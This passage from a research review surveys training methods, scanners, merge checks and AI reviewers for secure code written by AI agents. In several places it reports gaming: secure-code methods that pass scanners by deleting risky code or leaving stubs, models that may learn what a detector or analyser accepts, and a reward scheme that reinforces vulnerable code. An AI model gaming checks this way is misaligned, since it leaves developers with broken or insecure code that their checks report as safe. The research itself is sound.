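GPT-5.6-Sol then read the records of both agents' work and labelled three kinds of behaviour: planning (naming a security risk and proposing a response), coding (adding a protection) and testing (checking a security property). A behaviour counted as relevant only if it addressed the vulnerability the task was designed to expose. The less secure agent was less than half as likely as the other to plan and test for the hidden requirement.

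The table shows how closely each relevant behaviour was related to passing the security tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The first column of figures compares the two agents on tasks where both wrote working code.

| Relevant behaviour | Difference between the agents | GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coding | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Testing | 0.19 | 0.20 |

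The coding figures are unsurprising, because an agent that adds the right protection should usually pass a test for it. The planning figures are more informative because planning comes before the code. The evidence for testing is weak, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.36 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own programs.

The total number of security tests, relevant or not, had a slightly negative correlation with secure code (−0.19), perhaps because agents test more when a task is hard. All of these results are correlations, and GPT-5.6-Sol labelled its own work, although the researchers did not tell it which agent had done the work when it judged relevance.

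### Four kinds of training example

The training tasks came from two benchmarks. In AutoBaxBench, as in BaxBench, models write new web backends, and in PatchEval-Gen they add features to existing projects. MiniMax M2.7, an open model, attempted 240 of these tasks 20 times each, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model, on those attempts, adjusting it to make it more likely to produce the same answers.

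| Task | What the agent receives | What it has to produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | A description of the feature | Code that passes the functional and security tests | 505 |
| Security-focused coding | The description and the specific weakness or vulnerability | Code that passes the functional and security tests | 938 |
| Security planning | The description and a list of possible weaknesses | The weaknesses that apply | 95 |
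| Security testing | The description and the weakness | A test that tells the vulnerable version from the secure one | 110 |

The first task comes closest to vibe coding, but in the training data its prompt includes a general reminder to follow best security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities.

To find out whether the planning and testing examples helped, the researchers trained another copy of the model on 1,670 examples of the two coding tasks alone.

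### A reward for working but vulnerable code

After this supervised training, the researchers tried two ways to improve the agent further. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Functional and security tests determine the reward.

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch, meaning no set of code changes | −1 |
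| A patch that can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Code that fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Working but vulnerable code | 0.5 |
| Code that passes both kinds of test | 1 |

The training method then compares each attempt with the others in its group, which are attempts at the same task:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Âᵢ is its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The researchers used only groups in which the rewards differed and at least one was positive.

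The reward of 0.5 for working but insecure programs lets an agent learn from tasks it never solves securely. If only programs that were both working and secure earned a reward, a working but insecure program would score no higher than a broken one. But when only some programs in a group work and none of those is secure, they have the highest advantage, so training reinforces vulnerable code.

### Hints for one copy of the model

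The second method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives the task with security hints, and the other, the student, receives the task alone. At every token of the student's attempt, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's. This is meant to make the student behave as if it had received the hints.

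The published loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds up the following term over all the tokens of an attempt and averages the sum over attempts:

D( π(next token | x̃, attempt so far) ‖ π(next token | x, attempt so far) )

Here, π is the model's probability distribution, x is the task, x̃ is the task with the hints, and D measures how far apart the distributions with and without the hints are. The published version also blocks updates through the teacher's side, so only the student learns from the comparison.

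GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the hints after seeing the task, the vulnerability record and the security tests. The hints had four levels of detail, from the category of weakness to concrete inputs that trigger the flaw. Naming only the category barely improved the security of the teacher's code. The most detailed hints helped more, so the researchers used those.

This seems to conflict with BRACE, where naming likely weaknesses helped considerably. Wang and colleagues suggest that their agent had difficulty turning a category into a specific threat to the code it was writing. This may be harder in a whole project than in the short tasks on which BRACE gained most. The AutoBaxBench prompt also already listed the possible weaknesses, so naming the category again added little.

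The hint-based version also received rewards for passing tests, so comparing it with the reward-only version shows what hints add to rewards, but not how well hints work alone.

### How much the training helped

The table shows average results over three runs on PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench.

| Version of Qwen 3.5 35B | PatchEval-Gen: functional | PatchEval-Gen: joint | AutoBaxBench: functional | AutoBaxBench: joint |
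|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Coding examples only | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| All four kinds of example | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Four kinds, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Four kinds, then rewards and hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

The planning and testing examples seem to have helped on AutoBaxBench, where the joint pass rate was eight points higher than with coding examples alone. On PatchEval-Gen, which is closer to everyday work on existing software, the best version gained only two points over the untrained model.

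The last two rows don't show performance on new tasks. The researchers used 100 of PatchEval-Gen's 200 tasks for supervised training and the other 100 for the later stage, so none were held out for testing the final versions. They also divided all of AutoBaxBench between the two stages.

Wang and colleagues report that the hints lowered the functional pass rate compared with supervised training alone, from 62.0% to 60.0% on PatchEval-Gen and from 47.7% to 46.8% on AutoBaxBench. They attribute this to the model overemphasizing security. The drops are small enough that they could be due to chance, and both rates are still higher than before training.

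BaxBench and SusVibes provide a better test because their tasks were not in the training data. On BaxBench, the joint pass rate rose by up to 6.9 points. The reward-only version did best there and also wrote more working code, with its functional rate rising from 32.9% to 41.1%. All the trained versions improved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary bug fixes, from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%. So training for security doesn't have to make an agent worse at other programming.

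The researchers also looked separately at tasks with types of weakness that were not in the training data. The table shows numbers of tasks, calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Tasks with unseen weaknesses | Version | Working programs | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Before training | 16 | 6 (7.7%) |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Rewards | 26 | 12 (15.4%) |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Rewards and hints | 30 | 15 (19.2%) |
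| BaxBench, 140 tasks | Before training | 44 | 15 (10.7%) |
| BaxBench, 140 tasks | Rewards | 55 | 25 (17.9%) |
| BaxBench, 140 tasks | Rewards and hints | 56 | 19 (13.6%) |

The largest gain, 11.5 points on SusVibes, is statistically significant. Much of it came from writing more working code. The number of working but vulnerable programs also rose, from 10 to 15, although their share of the working programs fell from 63% to 50%. On BaxBench, the version with hints wrote 12 more working programs than the untrained model, but only four more that were secure.

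A weakness counted as "unseen" if its exact CWE number did not appear in the training data, even if a closely related weakness did. For example, unsafe file uploads counted as unseen although the agent had trained on path traversal, which Wang and colleagues point out is similar.

SusVibes is also not fully independent of the training data. Two of the SecureVibe researchers helped create SusVibes, and the team built PatchEval-Gen with the same method, though they removed vulnerabilities that appeared in both datasets. The agents often searched online for the original fixes to the SusVibes projects, so the researchers blocked them from retrieving code that way during the evaluation.

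### Other sources of feedback

SecureVibe needs a working security test for every task, and such tests are expensive to write. Three other methods use cheaper feedback.

For *SecCoderX*, described in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect whether a piece of code contains a specified weakness. They then used the detector's output as the reward for training a second model to write code. On four collections of labelled code, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable examples on average, but only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable.

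The training had no functional tests either. Instead, secure code received a higher reward if it was similar in length and structure to what the model had written before training. This discourages empty programs, but it also favours small additions to the old design, which work better for adding a missing bounds check than for correcting a design that is wrong from the start.

Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% on a measure that gives secure programs credit for how well they work. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Half of that average comes from a benchmark where a language model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, the score rose by 1.4 points.

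In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first showed a model the relevant written security rules, such as using the safe version of a function that loads configuration files, and had it write out its security reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers that passed their checks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model earned the full reward on security tasks for code that Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru accepted, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and nothing for vulnerable code. On separate programming tasks, it earned rewards for passing functional tests.

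The size of the improvement depended on the benchmark. On CodeLMSec, which uses static analysis, the 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, its joint pass rate rose only from 48% to 52%. The CWEval scores in the paper are all multiples of four points, so that gain may come from a single task.

Two older methods, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), taught models to prefer secure code by contrasting it with insecure code. When Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder to the same model, the model's score on CWEval fell from 48% to 20%, even though its 97.9% on CodeLMSec, which uses static analysis, was almost as high as PurpCode's.

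*GoodVibe* trains a model on secure example answers but changes only a small part of it. Thang and colleagues had a model classify code as secure or insecure and measured which of its neurons, the small units that make up the network, most affected the classification. They then fine-tuned the 50 most influential neurons in each layer, in groups that changed together. This adjusted an average of 1.9 million numbers instead of about nine billion.

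The average share of code that a language-model judge rated safe rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. With GPT-5.2 as the judge instead, the gains were much smaller, from 46.1% to 75.5% in C++ and from 66.7% to 71.5% in Java. The team ran no attacks or functional tests on this code, though the models' scores on general benchmarks fell by only about 1% on average.

The method worked less well with randomly chosen neurons, so the choice of neurons mattered. But more than half of the improvement in C++ remained with random neurons, so a good part of it came simply from training on secure examples.

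In Java, asking for secure code worked nearly as well as training. Untrained models told to write code "in a secure manner" reached 75.0%, one point below models trained with GoodVibe and not given the instruction. In C++, the same instruction brought the untrained models to only 51.6%. Users could therefore get some of the benefit of training by asking for secure code, although GoodVibe is meant to help people who don't ask.

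GoodVibe's test questions are also a poor substitute for ordinary requests, because they come from CyberNative, which includes explicit requests for unsafe code.

| Method | What supplies the training signal | Static analysis or a model as judge | Executed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureVibe | Functional and security tests, with hints in one version | Not the main measure | Up to 6.9 points higher on BaxBench |
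| SecCoderX, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | A trained vulnerability detector | 61.5% → 69.4% secure on CyberSecEval | 32.9% → 34.3% on CWEval |
| PurpCode, 14 billion parameters | Written rules, then a static analyser | 39.6% → 98.4% secure on CodeLMSec | 48% → 52% on CWEval in Python |
| GoodVibe, average of six models | Secure example answers | 35.1% → 87.5% rated safe in C++ | None for security |

SecCoderX and PurpCode both improved more on checks that resembled their training signal than on executed tests. The models may partly have learned what a detector or analyser accepts. But the benchmarks contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

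### Common weaknesses and project-specific rules

None of these experiments shows that training can teach a project's own security policy. Their training data was based on catalogued types of weakness or general coding rules, and GoodVibe explicitly excludes flaws that depend on several files or on where the code will run.

SecureVibe comes closest, because its agents work in real projects and can read the existing safeguards. But its planning task asks the agent to choose from a list of weaknesses. In the OpenEMR task from CASE-Bench, the right choice would be something like "missing authorization", which doesn't identify the permission a clinician needs. An agent could choose correctly and still write code that lets the wrong people change the record.

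The test sets can't settle the matter either. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which introduced SusVibes, reports that the benchmark's requests don't mention the security concern, so they do test implicit requirements. Some of the repairs behind the tasks may depend on the project's own rules, but the SecureVibe results don't separate those from repairs that would suit any project. Only 13 of the 186 tasks concern access control, where such rules are most common. BaxBench can't test for such rules because its projects start empty.

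Teaching a fixed rule would also be wrong for a model that many organisations share, because their rules can conflict, as in the example of the two companies' logs. Training could instead teach the model to look for the rule each project follows. Researchers could test this by training an agent on one set of projects and then giving it the same task in two new projects whose existing code follows opposite rules.

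PurpCode gave a language model the documentation for rarely violated analyser rules, including one about encrypting Amazon storage, and had it write code that broke them. This produced about 2,500 confirmed examples for training. An organisation could try the same with its own policies if it could write an automatic check for each one, but PurpCode tested only published rules.

When the rule is in neither the request nor the code, the agent has to ask the user. SecureVibe's reward scale would discourage this, because an agent that ended its attempt with a question instead of a patch would earn −1, less than it would earn for code that doesn't work.

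## Checking generated code and blocking what fails

Training and better instructions make secure code more likely, but neither guarantees that a particular change is secure. A team can also check every change before it merges into the project's shared code and block those that fail. This works only if the checker can recognise the missing requirement. Many scanners can look for a file name that reaches the disk unchecked. But before any scanner can check that support staff are barred from reading customers' reports, someone has to write that rule in a form the scanner can use.

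### Static analysis compared with attacks

In their main CASE-Bench experiment, Yu and colleagues used both static analysis and attacks to check all 28,984 programs that had passed the functional tests. They ran the static queries in the analysers CodeQL and Joern. This had an advantage over an ordinary scan because the researchers chose the queries for the type of weakness that each task was known to make likely.

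| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. If a team had used these queries to decide what to merge, 13,916 programs would have passed, and 63% of those were vulnerable to the attack. Without any check, 76% of the merged programs would have been vulnerable, so a clean scan was only weak evidence that a program was safe.

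The alarms were more reliable, with 87% of them on programs that the attack broke. That figure is high partly because most of the programs were vulnerable. If only 5% had been vulnerable, the same miss rate (40%) and false-alarm rate (27%) would have produced eight or nine false alarms for every real flaw found. There would have been fewer if some of the alarms counted as false were about other flaws.

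The queries did better on the projects' original code, where they missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the repaired ones. Generated code may be harder to judge because it often contains something that looks like a defence. The queries missed flaws such as a bounds check that was off by one.

The choice of checker also changed which methods of selecting context looked best. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while Claude Code's selection and path tracing did better when tested with attacks. Yu and colleagues conclude that if a study had used only static analysis, code would have scored well merely for containing defensive patterns.

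Test attacks also miss some flaws. For 40 of the tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the original attack, for example with the harmful input encoded differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original.

### A scorer that searched for text

Compliance checks often search configuration files for particular settings. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, Vanta compared a simple scorer of this kind with a language model that graded the same programs without being told which model or prompt had produced them. The two graders disagreed on 27 of 216 checklist judgments, and the scorer was stricter in 21 of them. The disagreements alone don't prove that the scorer was wrong, but people who checked its failures by hand raised its total from 157 satisfied items to 169.

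Many of the wrongly failed items came from careful engineering. One database configuration stored the number of days to keep backups in a variable, with a default of 30 and a minimum of seven. The scorer checked for a number written directly in the setting, so it counted the control as missing. It also flagged a rule that rejected connections from the whole internet, because the rule contained the address range it rejected. Some programs stored uploads under names generated by the server, which prevents path traversal, but failed an item that checked for a function to clean the user's file name.

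The scorer also wrongly passed the configuration that skipped the final database backup outside production, because a condition elsewhere in the file set the dangerous value. Vanta recommends working out the final values before checking them and auditing a scanner's passes as carefully as its failures. Vanta's scorer was deliberately basic, and the study did not test commercial or widely used policy tools.

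### Code that passes because it does nothing

A checker that looks only for vulnerabilities can also reward broken code. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-evaluated four methods supposed to make models write safer code. Two, SVEN and SafeCoder, are training methods. A third, CodeGuard+, steers the model's choice of words as it writes. The fourth, PromSec, scans the code and revises the request until the scanner finds nothing.

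Unmodified DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote 146 working programs that a scanner flagged as insecure. The table shows how many of these tasks ended in code that passed the scanners but no longer worked, and how many of those failures came from deleting the risky code.

| Method | Passed the scanners but stopped working | Of these, risky code deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |
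| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |

In one task, CodeGuard+ left only the imports and the first line of the function. A few other outputs were unrelated to the request or nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

PromSec is the closest of the four to a merge check, because it keeps going until the scanner finds no problems. On one set of tasks, it raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs that the scanner Bearer rated secure from 64% to 73%. But the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed both those tests and three scanners fell from 32% to 24%. These models are old, and current ones may be less likely to delete code. Even so, a merge check that scans code without running functional tests can't distinguish a repair from a deletion.

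*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but only 15.5% passed every analyser and also worked.

Dai and colleagues also checked by hand how well scanners and language models judged code from SVEN. Their published counts cover 42 programs, half of them vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
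|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program as vulnerable, so it caught all the vulnerable ones, but its verdicts did not distinguish them from the rest. The sample is small and comes from one model and one method, but it shows why a checker's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

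### Design rules that analysers can't check

A project's own security rules are often part of its design. Languages exist for describing such designs, but Peldszus and colleagues report that these languages typically offer no way to check whether the code follows the design. Existing analysers don't check this either, because they search for known kinds of weakness and have no access to the design.

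In the researchers' example of a hospital records system, doctors must log in before they edit a record, and the database stores login details as hashes. The table shows roughly how the work for rules like these would be split between a tool and a person.

| Design rule | What an analyser can look for | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords are stored as hashes | Weak or missing hash functions | Which fields hold passwords, if their names don't make it obvious |
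| Patient data stays out of the logs | A path from the data to a log | Which data is confidential |
| Only certain staff may edit a record | A missing call to a named permission check | Who may edit it, and which check enforces that |

Even when a check is relevant, it may be hard to connect to the design. Peldszus and colleagues found that the descriptions of analysers' checks often refer to very general weaknesses, so one check could relate to many parts of a design. The number of these connections overwhelmed security experts who explored them.

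Tools like F\* and Frama-C can prove that code has a precisely stated property, and programmers use them on critical components such as cryptographic libraries. They need detailed formal specifications and a lot of expert time, so they are rarely practical for an ordinary web application. They also prove only the properties that someone has specified.

### Blocking a merge

Automatic security checks on pull requests are now common. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub combines its own security checks with reviews by Copilot and scans of the whole repository. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Security also checks pull requests, through GitHub's automation service. No published experiment appears to compare similar projects with and without these checks, so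 nobody knows how many vulnerabilities they keep out.

Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes how the internet company blocks merges that break its own rules. Any employee with the relevant expertise can propose a standard, and the person responsible for that area decides whether to approve it. Each requirement uses the word SHOULD or MUST. An AI reviewer starts flagging violations as soon as a standard is approved. It can block a merge only after a separate decision to enforce the standard, and only if the violated requirement uses MUST.

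A process like this could handle the logging rule that reviewers agreed on in a meeting. Once someone wrote "every download MUST be logged" and the responsible person approved it, the reviewer would no longer need to infer the rule from the code. The team could watch the warnings for a few weeks before letting them block anyone's work.

In about four months, Cloudflare's reviewer flagged nearly 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them. Reimann doesn't report how many of the findings were correct, or how many concerned security rather than other things the standards cover, like reliability and programming style.

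A security test can also block a merge, if someone writes the attack. A team can often reuse existing tests for generic weaknesses, but to test its own access rules, it has to decide who should be refused and write a test that attempts access as that person.

The tests also have to accept good code and reject code that does nothing. Yu and colleagues tried programs that refused every request, and had to strengthen the functional tests for six of their 145 tasks before all such programs failed. Their reviewer also wrote solutions without seeing the official repairs, and these helped to show that the tests didn't require one particular fix. Both precautions would suit a team that writes its own tests.

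### Rules that a program can apply

Some rules are exact enough for an ordinary program to enforce. Policy tools such as Open Policy Agent and Checkov can read a planned cloud configuration and reject it if, say, a database accepts connections from the whole internet. Unlike a language model, these tools give the same result every time for the same configuration.

Vanta argues that tools like these could have blocked one of the four dangerous flaws in its SOC 2 study, the skipped database backup, but it didn't run them on the programs to check. The other three flaws were in application code, which policies about cloud settings don't cover.

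Cloudflare divides the work the same way. It turns language-specific rules that can be checked mechanically into settings for a linter, a program that checks source code, and leaves the rest to the AI reviewer. The linter finishes in milliseconds, while the reviewer usually takes a couple of minutes.

The organisation has to supply the policy for checking generated code, and that policy has to be far more precise than a sentence in an instruction file. Few of the security rules in Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files were precise enough.

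### Safe defaults

A platform can also turn on security settings by default, so that neither the user nor the model has to. Amazon, for example, encrypts stored files and blocks public access to them even when a generated uploader doesn't switch on either protection. The original models' uploaders in Vanta's test still lacked four other controls: a rule requiring encrypted connections, a setting to keep old versions of files, access logs and rules for deleting old data.

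A safe option helps less reliably when it isn't the default. Amazon's database service can generate the master password itself and keep it out of the configuration tool's records. Four of the six database configurations in Vanta's study used this option. The other two generated the password in the configuration tool, which stores it in its records in plain text. One of those two, written by Claude Opus 5, included a comment describing this exposure.

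Defaults can also turn a hidden security mistake into a visible fault. If a database refused every request until someone wrote an access rule, a forgotten rule would produce a broken page instead of a leak. The user would notice and ask the agent for a fix. This default is safer only if the agent then writes the right rule, and Deng and colleagues found many fixes that removed an error by weakening a protection.

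The platform's maker supplies the policy in this case, so the policy has to suit almost every customer. Blocking public access to storage is a good default because few people want strangers to read their files. But a default can't specify whether a customer's accountant may read a report. None of the studies described here gave models the same task with and without a safe default, so it is uncertain how much safe defaults improve generated code.

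### Review by a second model

A second model can read a code change and look for mistakes that no fixed rule describes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. All had been merged, so the projects' own reviews had not stopped them.

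Each agent received the change, its description and the whole repository, with no hint about the flaw. It could report any number of problems, but got credit only for explaining what caused the vulnerability. In one task from Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in isolation, the change made a function expect a different kind of table number, but one caller still passed the old kind. A general warning about table bounds earned no credit, even if it pointed to the right line.

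Each of the eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. The best four, Grok 4.6, GPT-6-Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, each found about three in four, with no statistically significant difference between them. On vulnerabilities that few other models found, these four found about half, while the other four found at most one in five. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, or about 9%.

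In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A merge check might still have stopped such a change, but the programmer would have been told to fix something else and might have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

Claude Opus 5.5 both took part in the study and judged the findings, which could have biased the verdicts in its favour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict 96.9% of the time. The researchers examined 25 disagreements by hand and sided with Opus in 21 of them.

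The study doesn't measure how often the agents would block a harmless change, because findings that didn't match the known flaw might have been false alarms or real bugs that nobody had recorded. Yang and colleagues also gave the agents a repaired version of every change, and the agents often wrote nearly the same finding for the repaired version as for the flawed one. A merge check that relied on those findings could keep blocking a change after the programmer had fixed it.

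These results also come from flaws that can be explained from the code. Review works much less well when the right answer depends on a decision that people made. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the instruction files that coding agents read. The two better AI reviewers caught only 3.9% and 3.2% of what the human reviewers did. In one NVIDIA project, the author had decided to support only Python 3.12 and to leave out GPU support for now, and OpenAI's Codex recommended the opposite on both points. A reviewer can hardly uphold decisions it doesn't know about, though the two studies are too different to compare their percentages directly.

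There is some evidence that review improves the final code. In Kabanov's experiment, a separate security review raised the joint pass rate by a few points, but in Deng and colleagues' replays, asking an agent to review its own changes made little difference.

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its code reviewer found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. The reviewer checks every internal pull request at the company. OpenAI is reporting on its own system, but the result fits the Wasmtime example, where the evidence was in code that the change hadn't touched.

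### Tools that write a threat model for the project

Some security agents try to work out a project's requirements before they look for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, Codex Security reads the repository and writes a threat model that describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team can edit this model. The agent then searches for vulnerabilities, ranks them by their likely effect on the system and, where possible, tests them in an isolated copy before reporting them. It also proposes repairs. If a user changes the importance of a finding, the agent can revise the threat model for later scans.

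Codex Security can scan a project one commit at a time, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation. A cloud version continuously reviews new commits and prepares fixes for people to approve, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*. OpenAI has also published the command-line tool's source code but restricts access to the scanner itself, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*.

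OpenAI says false alarms fell by more than half across all repositories during the private test, and repeated scans of one repository produced 84% less noise. It gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many false alarms remain. In 30 days, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, about one per hundred commits. Those figures don't show how many vulnerabilities it missed.

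Outside evidence is less favourable. Yang and colleagues ran Codex Security as a static scan of each change and compared it with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool. Codex Security's detection rate was 8.3 percentage points lower, mostly because it more often reported nothing. OpenAI may have accepted that loss to reduce noise. The static scan left out the step where the agent runs the code to try to confirm a flaw, so the full product could perform differently.

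By contrast, Anthropic's Defending Code, a published example of how to set up a security agent, found 7.7 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than the same model did without it, counting only the tasks it completed. It also cost more and produced more findings for people to read.

Neither result isolates the effect of the threat model. A fair test would run the same agent with no threat model, with one it wrote, and with one the team had corrected. Comparing the last two matters most for unstated requirements, because a threat model based on the repository can include only what can be learned from the repository. It might include OpenEMR's permission for amending patient records, for example, but someone from the team would have to add a rule that was agreed only in a meeting.
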